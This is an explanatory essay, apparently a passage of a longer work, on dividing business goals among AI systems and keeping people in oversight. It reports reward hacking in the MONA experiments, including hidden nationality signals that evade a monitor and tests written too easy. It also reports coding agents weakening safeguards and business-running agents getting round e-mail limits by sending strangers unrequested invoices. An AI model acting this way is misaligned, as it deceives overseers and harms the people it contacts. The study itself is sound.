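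The shop could enforce its weekly e-mail limit in the same way, by having the program that sends messages refuse to send any customer a third one in a week. The program would have to count the right thing, though. In Heng's first attempt, the software made no difference in 27 runs because it counted entries in an internal ledger, while the agents went over their limit on commands.

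## What can people check, and where should they use AI?

A program can enforce a limit of two e-mails per customer per week, but a person has to choose that limit and notice when it is no longer right. People still make such decisions, however much of the other work AI systems do. The decisions fall into six jobs, and the manager of a single part, here the shop's e-mail, usually has only some of the information needed to do them.

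| Job | Information it needs | Does the e-mail manager have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the division | How strongly each part affects the others | Only for effects on e-mail |
| Setting a target | What the company wants from the part, and how the number could rise without providing it | Knows the tricks, but may not know what the company needs |
| Setting limits | What harm the part could do to customers and other parts | Mostly harm that shows up as complaints about e-mail |
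| Approving outputs | What good work looks like, and how other parts will use it | Yes for plain mistakes, less often for fit with other parts |
| Watching the combined result | G, and what G would be without each part | No |
| Stopping or redrawing a part | What depends on the part, and who else could do its work | Can stop it, but may not know what else would stop |

Approving outputs is the job she can do best by herself. She can tell a good subject line from a misleading one, but her reports don't show when an e-mail has sold out a kettle that the shop has just paid to advertise. If the shop has a manager for each part but none for the whole, nobody is choosing how to divide the goal or watching the combined result.

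*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This control always belongs to a particular person or group at a particular level, so the e-mail manager can be in control of e-mail while the directors have lost control of revenue. Chin and colleagues also say that a lower goal must both serve the goal above it and avoid working against the goals beside it. The e-mail manager can check whether her goal serves the one above it if someone has told her what that goal is. To check whether it works against the other managers' goals, she needs their information.

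*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, proposes that a team keep a register of all the work it has delegated to AI, including why it delegated the work, how much freedom each agent has, and how well each agent has performed. The team should be able to give any of this work back to a person easily and without embarrassment, because teams under pressure to produce more tend to delegate more and more.

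### Does approving every part approve the whole?

A company can divide the approval of outputs among many people, since each reviewer needs to understand only one part. Approving every part may not ensure that the whole is fine, but some AI researchers have relied on a version of that assumption for a different purpose, which is to supervise an AI system whose finished work is too difficult for any person to judge.

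Paul Christiano proposed *iterated amplification* for this. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains how it works. Suppose someone wants to know whether the shop should open a warehouse in Ireland.

1. The person splits this hard question into easier ones, such as what the warehouse would cost and how many orders it would bring in.
2. An AI system answers the easier questions.
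3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the hard question.
4. Developers train a stronger system to give that combined answer directly.
5. The stronger system answers the easier questions in the next round, so the person can now start from a harder question.

The person only has to split questions well and combine the answers properly, and never has to judge an answer that is beyond them. The research organisation Ought studied the broader idea, called *factored cognition*, of breaking complex thinking into small pieces that separate people or models can handle.

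Ought wanted an alternative to *end-to-end optimisation*, in which developers train one system on the final goal with no human-chosen intermediate targets. A system scored only on its final output may learn to look good during training instead of doing what people want. If developers build the system from small, separately trained parts, people have a better chance of verifying what each part does. Ought expected some end-to-end training to remain necessary, but thought that reducing it even partly would help.

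*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested amplification on algorithmic problems with known answers, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and compared it with ordinary training on the correct answers. Amplification solved the problems with at worst a modest slowdown, but it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples to learn how to split the problems.

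*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took decomposition much further, applying it to a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that requires just over a million moves. Even an agent that got 99.999% of moves right would finish without a mistake only about once in 36,000 attempts. The researchers had several agents work out each move separately and then vote, and the system made no errors. They also suggest this approach could improve safety, because agents that each work on one tiny step have little opportunity to conspire.

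These results are good evidence that correct parts can produce a correct whole when every part has a right answer and the method of combining them is sound. In the Towers of Hanoi, a solution is correct if every move is correct, so nobody has to judge anything else, but this is rarely true of a company's work.

Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, named the assumption the *part-to-complete generalization* hypothesis. It holds that if the solutions to the parts of a task fit human values, the complete solution will fit them too. In the system they propose, a very capable planning model splits a task, and a model of roughly human ability solves each part and judges the solution. The planner puts the parts together, and a program checks that the result is correct. Nobody judges whether the result is acceptable. Mai and colleagues hope the planner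 will learn the intention behind the approvals and apply it to the whole. They report no experiments and say others need to test the hypothesis.

They also give an example in which it fails. An AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. It can combine three parts, each harmless on its own, which ask a person for their favourite restaurants, find a restaurant that everybody likes, and book a table. A sensible program asks everyone, finds a restaurant they all like and books it. A bad program books every restaurant that anyone mentions before looking for one they all like. If six people name three different restaurants each, the bad program could make 18 bookings for one dinner. A reviewer who saw only the three parts would approve both programs.

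Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the planner may combine parts. For instance, banning loops inside loops would have prevented the extra bookings. They also suggest showing the human-level model a summary of the whole solution.

Mai and colleagues' scoring rule might create a problem of its own, because it adds up the approvals for all the parts. If each approval is a positive number, the planner can raise its score by splitting a task into more parts, including trivial ones. They warn against parts that are too simple, because more of the reasoning then moves into how the planner combines them.

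Experiments with teams of agents suggest that companies shouldn't rely on the hypothesis. When the robot-planning agents received no corrections, they often got perfect scores for their own robots even though those robots collided with other agents' robots. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that splitting a harmful task into parts can hide its purpose from a model that would have refused the whole task.

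*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends delegating a task only if someone can precisely verify the outcome, which favours dividing a company's goal into small parts with clear results. But the smaller the parts are, the more the overall result depends on how they fit together, and people who review single parts can't see that.

### Judging results or judging steps

Reviewers also have to decide whether to judge a system's results or the steps it takes to get them. Judging results takes less work, since the shop can count orders without understanding how the e-mail system got them, but the system may get them in a way that nobody would have allowed. Judging the steps, which is called *process supervision*, requires the reviewer to understand each one.

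Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine the two in a training method for reinforcement learning. They worked at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. The method addresses tricks that take several steps, where no step would earn the reward by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the step with the highest value of

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps.

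MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help in the long run, made without seeing what happens next. The optimisation is therefore short-sighted, and any foresight has to come from the overseer.

Suppose the shop's pricing system raises the price of a kettle from £30 to £40 on Monday and loses £500 in sales. On Friday it advertises "25% off", which brings the price back to £30, and earns an extra £2,000. Ordinary training credits Monday's increase with Friday's sales, so the system learns to do it again. With MONA, the reward for the increase is −£500 plus whatever the overseer thinks it is worth. If she sees no honest reason for the increase, she adds nothing, and the system learns to leave the price alone, even if she hasn't worked out that a fake sale was coming.

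Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three experiments. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. Another model scored the test cases for correctness but not for how well they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were far too easy. For example, if the task is to recognise prime numbers and all ten tests use primes, a program that always answers "yes" will pass. The model's programs scored well in training but badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests but higher on the thorough ones.

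This is also a clear failure of approving the parts, because every test case was correct and the fault lay in the set.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality pointed to it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, and the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income.

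Changing the nationality in this way made the ordinary model's decisions much worse but hardly affected the MONA model's, which were about as good as possible without using nationality. The researchers also accidentally ran the experiment once with the monitor's score reversed, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still hid the information, so the penalty can't have caused it to do so.

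In the third experiment, a program on a simple simulated grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but there were two boxes, so a program could score twice by blocking the camera with one of them. Programs that planned far enough ahead found this trick, but the short-sighted MONA program didn't. When the researchers made the approval very inaccurate, the MONA program could no longer do the task reliably. Letting it plan a little further ahead restored good performance without bringing the trick back.

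Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval has to depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on its actual results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each rewritten application by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking whether that decision was right. The hidden signals came back, because a summary with the right tone led the fixed copy to the rewarded decision.

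This conflicts with much of the advice on scoring parts. Difference rewards, holdout groups and reruns all score a part by results, to keep the score close to G. If G leaves out something important, such as fairness to loan applicants, a score that follows G more closely is also better at training the system to use the trick. A company could perhaps train a system on approvals and use measured results only to decide whether to keep it. But if it keeps whichever version has the best results month after month, it is still slowly optimising for results.

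MONA also reduces performance, because a system can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its point. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. They would hardly have approved it in advance. MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately.

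In January 2025, MONA's developers didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm, and suggested closer monitoring instead. That reason is weaker now. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). But MONA's experiments with language models had only two steps each, so it is hard to know how well it would work for an agent that takes thousands.

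### Four conditions for using AI

Some parts of a company are much easier to oversee than others. AI is a better choice for a part when four conditions hold.

- People can measure the result quickly and reliably. Clicks on an e-mail arrive within a day, while loyalty takes years to show.
- The part has little effect on other parts. Correcting spelling on product pages affects hardly anything else, and changing prices affects almost everything.
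- The company can undo mistakes. It can restore a deleted page, but it can't take back an e-mail.
- Checking the work costs less than doing it.

Arithmetic makes the last condition more precise. Suppose a person needs *T* hours to do a task and *C* hours to check an AI system's version, and that version is good with probability *p*. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, using AI takes *C* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours on average, which saves time only if *C* is less than *pT*.

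The success rates in this sum come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents finished work for the company's researchers without human help. The first two rows of the table use figures for October. The last two use figures for August to mid-October, and their task lengths are assumptions.

| Work | Success without help | Task length | Checking must take less than |
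|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 3 hours | 83 minutes |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 35% | 6 hours | 126 minutes |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | 3 hours | 142 minutes |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | 3 hours | 45 minutes |

The limits are too strict in one way, since a person can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. They are also too loose, because they don't account for the mistakes a reviewer misses or the time spent giving instructions.

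The gap between 79% and 25% fits the condition about effects on other parts, because watching a training run changes nothing, while code that serves models has to work with a lot of other software. The gap fits the condition about measurement less well, because people can usually test code quickly, but code for serving models had the lower rate. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. Success rates don't measure how much harm a mistake does. An agent with an excellent record could still waste a great deal of computing time by overlooking a fault in a long training run.

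Rates like these can change quickly. The figure for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and had doubled by October. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise may not be due only to better agents. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for a company's own figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data suggested, and 41 times as long as Google's.

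In mathematics, some results can take much more effort to check than others. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Checking a formal proof by computer takes little effort, but checking an informal one takes experts' time, and a mistake can spread to other papers before anyone finds it.

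### Savings now, extra work later

Work can seem to meet all four conditions and still turn out badly if problems appear after the measurement ends. Ed Anderson, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, studied this in software with Geoffrey Parker and Burcu Tan. They interviewed people from junior developers to chief information officers and built simulations. They found that AI can create a lot of *technical debt*, meaning shortcuts that make work easier now but harder later. In long projects, especially those involving old code, this debt can cancel out much of the time that AI saved at first.

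Suppose a team needs 10 days to build each new feature of the shop's site. With AI it needs 6, but the shortcuts in each feature add half a day to every later one. The first four features take 27 days instead of 40, and a manager who measures the project at that point will be pleased. The ninth feature takes 10 days, the same as without AI. After seventeen features, the team has spent 170 days, the same total as without AI, and every later feature takes longer than it would have without AI.

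The size of the effect is uncertain because Anderson's results come from interviews and simulations, not measurements of finished projects. Better coding agents might also take fewer shortcuts or clean up old ones. Still, a company can protect itself fairly easily by measuring how long AI-written code takes to change six months later, as well as how long it took to write.

Anderson also concludes that organisations with less experienced workers should rely on AI less. These workers get the most help from AI at first, but they don't know enough about the wider system to recognise the debt. If Anderson is right, a company can't decide whether to delegate a task by looking at the task alone, because the same work may be safe to delegate in a team with an experienced reviewer and risky in a team without one.

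### More work than anyone can read

The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers' agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. If checking the results took only a tenth of that time, each researcher would spend more than four and a half hours a day on it. Running time doesn't measure useful output, and some researchers complained about "AI slop", or careless, low-quality work, but someone still has to look at poor work to reject it.

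Other users are moving the same way. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that more than 10% of people who use OpenAI's Codex tool manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. The median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

As the volume of work grows, the number of missed errors grows faster, because hurried reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose the shop's staff write 1,000 product descriptions a week, 5% of them with a serious error, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Ten errors get through. If an AI system writes 10,000 a week with the same error rate, and the reviewer has time to catch only 40%, 300 get through.

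*HAIF* recommends planning reviewers' time in advance, like any other work, and recording how often they accept something they should have rejected. The shop could estimate that rate by adding a few known mistakes to the work they review. Reviewer agents can take over some of the reading, but they have mostly been useful for catching obvious errors.

AI systems make some decisions too fast for people to approve each one. An advertising system may place thousands of bids in the time a person needs to read one, so people can only set limits beforehand and look at samples and totals afterwards. Samples can miss discrimination. Someone who read one of the loan summaries would have found nothing wrong, because the discrimination showed only when the researchers changed the nationality and compared the two versions. The shop could run similar checks by giving its pricing system two customers who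 differ only in their postcode.

Reviewers can also come to depend on the systems they are supposed to check. Chin and colleagues cite trials in which people who worked on fractions with an AI assistant, then lost it without warning, solved 57% of the problems in a test, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. In another study, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera found them less often after using AI continuously. Such losses matter little if the system is reliable and always available, but overseers need their skills for when the system is wrong. If a company requires a person to approve every output, and that person can no longer do the work, they may approve outputs without checking them.

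### What nobody wrote down

Suppose the shop's owner says, "Clear the old kettles before the new ones arrive." An experienced employee knows not to sell the ones customers returned as faulty, not to undercut the price the shop has just promised a hotel, and not to promote kettles while a kettle fire is in the news. The owner mentioned none of this and might not have thought of it if asked. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called what people know but can't fully put into words *tacit knowledge*. Trade unions have long exploited employers' dependence on it through work-to-rule protests, in which employees do exactly what the rules require and no more, which slows the work badly.

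A system whose only target is the number of old kettles in stock can't fill those gaps. A language model would probably hold back the faulty kettles, but it can't take the hotel into account if nobody recorded the promise. Companies can give agents more of their records and have them ask before they act. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which the AI model Claude found a fault in a data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Asking helps with gaps that the system detects, but it has no reason to ask about the hotel if it has no information that the hotel matters.

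Employees usually pick up this knowledge by doing ordinary work together, which is the work companies are most likely to give to AI. Anderson and other colleagues later modelled what happens to teams when AI joins them. Team members can specialise so much, and so quickly, that they no longer understand one another's work or know whom to ask. AI can also take over the tasks that used to teach people these things, and the team may not notice what it is forgetting. The people who choose how to divide the goal and who watch the combined result depend on this knowledge of how the parts fit together.

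The payments company Klarna found out how hard it can be to return work from AI to people. In 2024, it reported that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, with better customer satisfaction. It cut its workforce and credited AI, then admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. Chin and colleagues interpret this as a case where a company seemed to gain capacity while losing some of its ability to cope. New employees need time to learn what the old ones knew. A company that wants its people to be able to take over or redefine part of an AI system's work probably has to keep some of them doing work that AI could do more cheaply.

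## Is a set of narrow AI systems safer than one general agent, and can it compete?

A company that keeps people in charge of its AI systems has to pay their salaries, and it makes decisions more slowly. A competitor could save that money by giving its whole goal to one general AI agent. AI researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a company would be any safer dividing its goal among narrow AI systems, and whether it could survive the competition if it did.

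The engineer K. Eric Drexler started this debate with *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that a large collection of *AI services* could do everything for people that a single, very capable agent might do. An AI service is a system that performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part, with bounded time and resources. Many writers on AI risk had assumed instead that a very capable AI would be a single agent that improves itself and pursues a goal without limit.

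### Drexler's case for services

Drexler begins with the jobs people want AI to do, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient. None of these jobs needs every ability. But people also need new services when new jobs come up, so Drexler includes services that develop other services by interpreting a request, proposing designs, training a system and testing it. With these, the collection of services can eventually do any job, although each service does only its own.

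Drexler then argues that a bounded job gives a system no reason to seek power. Many writers worry about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek more money, more computers and no off switch, because these help with almost any goal. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. However intelligent a program is, access to a data centre next year won't help it translate one sentence now.

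A bounded task needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow subject. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a system trying to play the best possible game of chess could have a use for every computer it could reach. "Raise the number of visitors" is not a bounded task for the online shop's advertising system, because no number of visitors completes it. "Get as many visitors as you can this week for £5,000" is much closer, because it limits both time and spending.

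Drexler also thinks that strong optimisation can make a system safer. If developers select for speed and low cost as well as quality, a system that spends computation on anything outside its task will lose to one that doesn't. The AI researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary of Drexler's report that is also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, compares such systems to a racing car and a bus, each built for one purpose.

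Separate services also let people test a part before they use it, limit its information, erase its memory between jobs, and have independently built systems check its work. A general agent would need the same abilities and some way to coordinate them. In Drexler's view, putting them inside one opaque system only hides that complexity.

Drexler applies this to an example that others had used as a warning, in which an agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Cancer research consists of many different jobs, including developing techniques, running experiments, allocating funds and treating patients. The law already requires human oversight of several of them. He finds it hard to imagine why developers would treat all these jobs as a single task for one system to learn.

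### What people would still decide

Drexler distinguishes between taking part in the work, guiding it and monitoring it. People who guide the work set objectives and judge results, and those who monitor it watch for signs of danger. Neither group has to approve every step, so basic AI research could run quickly. Services that affect the public need more human involvement, but Drexler doesn't count this as a delay, because finding out what people want is part of designing the service.

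He expects companies and armies to hand AI systems the decisions that depend on speed, such as trading shares or intercepting missiles. But people usually have time to think about strategy, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for leaders to choose from. Leaders who choose this way can still react fast. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy includes very rapid responses.

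This depends on honest advice. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a warehouse that would earn the shop £100,000. The owner has a 50% chance of accepting the recommendation if the description is plain, and a 90% chance if it is flattering. If the shop scores the adviser on what its advice earns, the plain description has an expected score of £50,000 and the flattering one £90,000, so the adviser has an incentive to flatter. Drexler proposes scoring advice on the result it would have if the client accepted it. Both descriptions then score £100,000, and the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the owner. He adds that competition may still favour appealing advice over good advice, since clients choose their advisers.

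Drexler acknowledges that services can be dangerous. They could help criminals, make products more addictive, or interact in ways that resemble a dangerous agent. People could also use them to build such an agent. One of his examples is a reinforcement-learning system with full access to the internet, whose objective is to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It could bet that share prices will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. That system has a single, clearly measured target but almost no limits on how it can reach it.

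### Ngo's dilemma

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the report with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectual jobs before anyone built a single system that could do them all. He also thought a world of services would be less likely to end in catastrophe than one with a superhuman general agent. But he doubted whether the services could stay both safe and competitive.

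Ngo objects that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. In the shop, a program that only predicts clicks is easy to contain, but someone has to do all the planning around it. An agent that can plan a whole advertising campaign needs much less help but has many more ways to go wrong.

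Ngo also doubts that complex tasks split neatly. While writing his reply, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

Ngo accepts that a general system may have parts, as a brain does. But he thinks a system in which people must specify, or even understand, each part's job will lose to one that learns its own internal divisions. People use many of the same mental abilities for different tasks. If AI services come to need the same abilities as each other, it may be more efficient to combine the services in one system that can pick up new tasks quickly.

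Something also has to coordinate the services. For new and complicated work, this coordinator would need to understand the world broadly and plan over long periods. If it had a goal of its own, it could use the other services to pursue that goal. Shah answered that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services, and that people could monitor which services it called and what information it passed to them. He and Ngo therefore disagreed mainly about whether a coordinator built that way could compete.

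### The chief executive who can't improve the advice

Ngo's most concrete scenario starts with a company that does what Drexler recommends.

1. The chief executive gets strategic advice from one AI system, and another carries it out.
2. Both systems improve until the chief executive can't make either the advice or its execution any better.
3. The company removes the chief executive, who now only adds cost and delay.
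4. It merges its narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them.
5. Someone gives this system an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value".

Each step might look like an ordinary business improvement, but the company ends up with the kind of agent Drexler hoped to make unnecessary. He agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

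Drexler thought, however, that senior people would keep their authority, because giving up increasingly important decisions would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits. He made an exception for leaders forced out by more powerful people who no longer trust them. This exception applies to chief executives, since the board can dismiss them on behalf of the shareholders.

Shah expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions for a long time. He compared this to using Google Maps, where he follows the directions but checks that they don't lead onto a closed road. The AI adviser does most of the thinking, so a person who only checks whether the result makes sense need not slow the company much. Shah didn't expect any companies that appointed AI chief executives to gain a large advantage.

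He is probably right about speed when the decisions are few and large. If a plan will run for three months, a day of checking makes little difference. But a person can also make decisions worse. Suppose an AI adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them bad, and the chief executive overrules 10 of the bad ones and 40 good ones. These interventions help the company only if a bad recommendation costs more than four times what a good one earns.

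A very costly mistake could easily pass that threshold, so a careful company has a commercial reason to keep the chief executive. That reason is weaker if customers or the public would suffer most of the harm, because the company may not count it. The pressure to remove people could therefore be strongest where their judgment protects people outside the company.

### Will one system trained end to end win?

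Shah accepted much of Drexler's argument but doubted that structured systems would keep their lead. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had overtaken programs built from separate stages that people designed. Shah likewise expected that collections of services would come first, because they need less computing power, and that more integrated systems would gradually replace them.

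Drexler gave two reasons for expecting otherwise. First, training on one task didn't transfer well even between similar computer games, so he saw little sense in training one system to drive, hold a conversation and do AI research. Second, training on a single application leaves gaps. A car that learns only from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, but a separate model of human behaviour could learn about this from playgrounds, and many other services could use that model too.

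The two approaches can also mix. A commenter on Shah's summary imagined several services, including a translator and a keyboard that corrects spelling, sharing a language model that learns from each service's errors. People could still name every service and give it a separate job, but the services would no longer be trained separately. Shah agreed that this was possible and thought the main problem was that the services would increasingly communicate in a form that worked well for them but that people couldn't read.

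After discussing the report with Drexler, Shah separated the question of whether people can see and understand a system's parts from the question of whether the system pursues long-term goals. A system trained end to end could be opaque and still do only bounded tasks, so if that kind of training prevails, Drexler could be wrong about how systems are structured but still right about their goals. Shah thought it reasonable to expect such systems to specialise in bounded tasks, although he still worried that training might produce a system with hidden aims.

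### Which services come first?

Drexler hoped that protective services would be in place before anyone built a dangerous general agent. In an exchange with Shah, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned whether they would come first, because many of them seem to require broad judgment. For example, a system that predicts how a new technology will disrupt society would have to reason about situations with few precedents, so there is little data to train it on. A narrow system that finds technical solutions could do harm long before such protective services are ready.

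Dai thought that by the time a system could reason broadly enough to give such warnings, general AI would already be replacing the narrow services. Drexler had argued that general agents would require conceptual breakthroughs, but Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Shah thought this combination would differ from the agent Drexler had in mind, because nobody would have trained it as a whole towards one long-term goal, and people could read its plans before it acted.

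Language-model agents are quite close to Dai's combination. The models inside them also provide some of the protection Drexler called for, because they can predict fairly well what people would disapprove of. The protective and risky services therefore arrived at about the same time. Drexler's period of preparation never came, but there was also no long period in which only the risky services existed.

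### People with good tools

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks AI agents should be compared with people who have AI tools, whereas many arguments about competition compare them with unaided people. An art-making agent in 2022 would have worked much faster than an artist from 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 with the latest image software. If people get a tool version of each new ability, agents may never have an overwhelming lead in the work that matters.

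Grace sees three advantages that agents might keep over tools. Some abilities may be impossible to train without producing an agent. An agent can keep the final goal in mind at every stage, which a tool that handles only one stage can't do. An agent can also use its own abilities without the effort of picking up a tool.

The last advantage matters most in small, quick tasks. Being good at mental arithmetic may help someone buy cheaper groceries, but it matters less when choosing a mortgage, because anyone can take a minute to use a calculator. By this reasoning, the shop should let an AI system place its advertising bids, but it loses little by having a person choose next year's strategy with AI tools. Dividing any goal means giving up the second advantage.

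Trust is another reason to prefer people with tools. A company that can't predict what an agent will do may reasonably choose a slightly less capable arrangement. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. A commenter on her essay replied that if AI is better than people, two AI systems working together should outperform a person with an AI tool. But companies also value predictability, so better performance alone doesn't settle which they would choose.

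Grace also compares AI agents with corporations. She argues that a company trying to maximise revenue already pursues a goal with far more ability than any individual, and that people have kept the resulting problems under some control. She anticipates the reply that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them. Ngo's scenario would remove much of that restraint.

### What general models changed

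The AI industry did not develop quite as Drexler expected in 2019, when he pictured specialised systems for specialised jobs. Companies instead built *foundation models*, large models that learn from a very broad range of data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. One model can translate, write code, answer medical questions and help run a shop.

Critics argued in 2023 that Drexler's report had overlooked this possibility. In their invented example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion per task, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion if automated separately and just over $1 trillion with the general model. Automation would then spread to many tasks quickly instead of moving slowly from one to the next.

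The cost also means that only a few companies can build the best models, and many services share the same one. A fault in that model can appear in every service that uses it. This weakens Drexler's plan to have independent systems check each other, and it is why the financial-analysis company mentioned earlier ran its critics on a different company's models. But governments may find a few large developers easier to supervise than thousands of small ones.

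Drexler reassessed the report in 2023. He still thought its general picture fitted the facts, since people mostly used language models for particular, bounded services. He added that general abilities make specialisation easier, because a general model can take on a focused role after some extra training or just an instruction. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that one system could have a wide range of abilities without the complexity he had expected. He had still seen no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable or safer, although he now thought people would probably build them.

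Agents have since taken on much longer jobs. The best ones now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. A day's programming is still a bounded task, but the person who assigns it no longer has to split it into steps. Ngo's claim that systems would do better if people didn't specify every part looks right for this kind of work.

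Direct comparisons don't consistently favour single agents or teams. The robot-planning team produced better plans than a single agent once its members knew how they affected each other. However, AI organisations often scored worse on ethics than the same model did alone.

### AI systems that run businesses

The alternative to dividing a company's goal is to give an AI agent the whole business to run, and some researchers have tried this. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer, a bank account, e-mail and 72 hours, and told it to make as much money as possible, starting immediately (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026).

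The agents earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. They sent 2,797 e-mails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Almost all the agents spent most of the time paused, one for more than 40 hours in a row. The experiment cost about $2,800 in model use and another $360 from the agents' accounts.

The agent running on Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sold reviews of software code. It sent free reports to programmers until it reached its e-mail provider's limit. It then bought a subscription to another provider and sent 113 more e-mails before that provider blocked it too. Next it used the payment service Stripe, which e-mails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice. The agent sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a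 legitimate way to sell.

The agent running on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' e-mail addresses and repeatedly offered to rewrite their CVs. One recipient reported getting about three messages a day. When the agent reached its e-mail limit, it also turned to Stripe invoices.

This is a small, clumsy version of Drexler's system that maximises the flow of money into an account. It also tests Shah's point about readable plans. Bottleneck Labs could read the reasoning about the invoices, but it stopped the run and cancelled the invoices only after recipients had complained.

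A narrower target might not have prevented the spam. An agent scored on replies to its e-mails would also have had a reason to get round the sending limit, and the same tools to do it. Each limit covered one way of sending messages, but the agent could use several. The online shop's limit of two e-mails a week would work only if it applied to every system that can contact a customer, including the one that sends invoices.

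Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which an agent took over a working phone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to grow it as much as possible. The agent was much better at programming than at marketing. It made several useful changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It gained five users and no revenue, and the trial lost $447.

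In a more recent test with stricter rules, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest current models each started five businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000 and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. The table adds up the published results for all 15 businesses.

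| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra came first on average profit without selling anything. A model that did nothing would have beaten it. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales but spent more to get them. Profit over 77 hours is a poor measure of a new business, because most businesses have to spend money before they earn any. The agents' target was the company-wide objective, but measuring it over so short a period rewarded inactivity.

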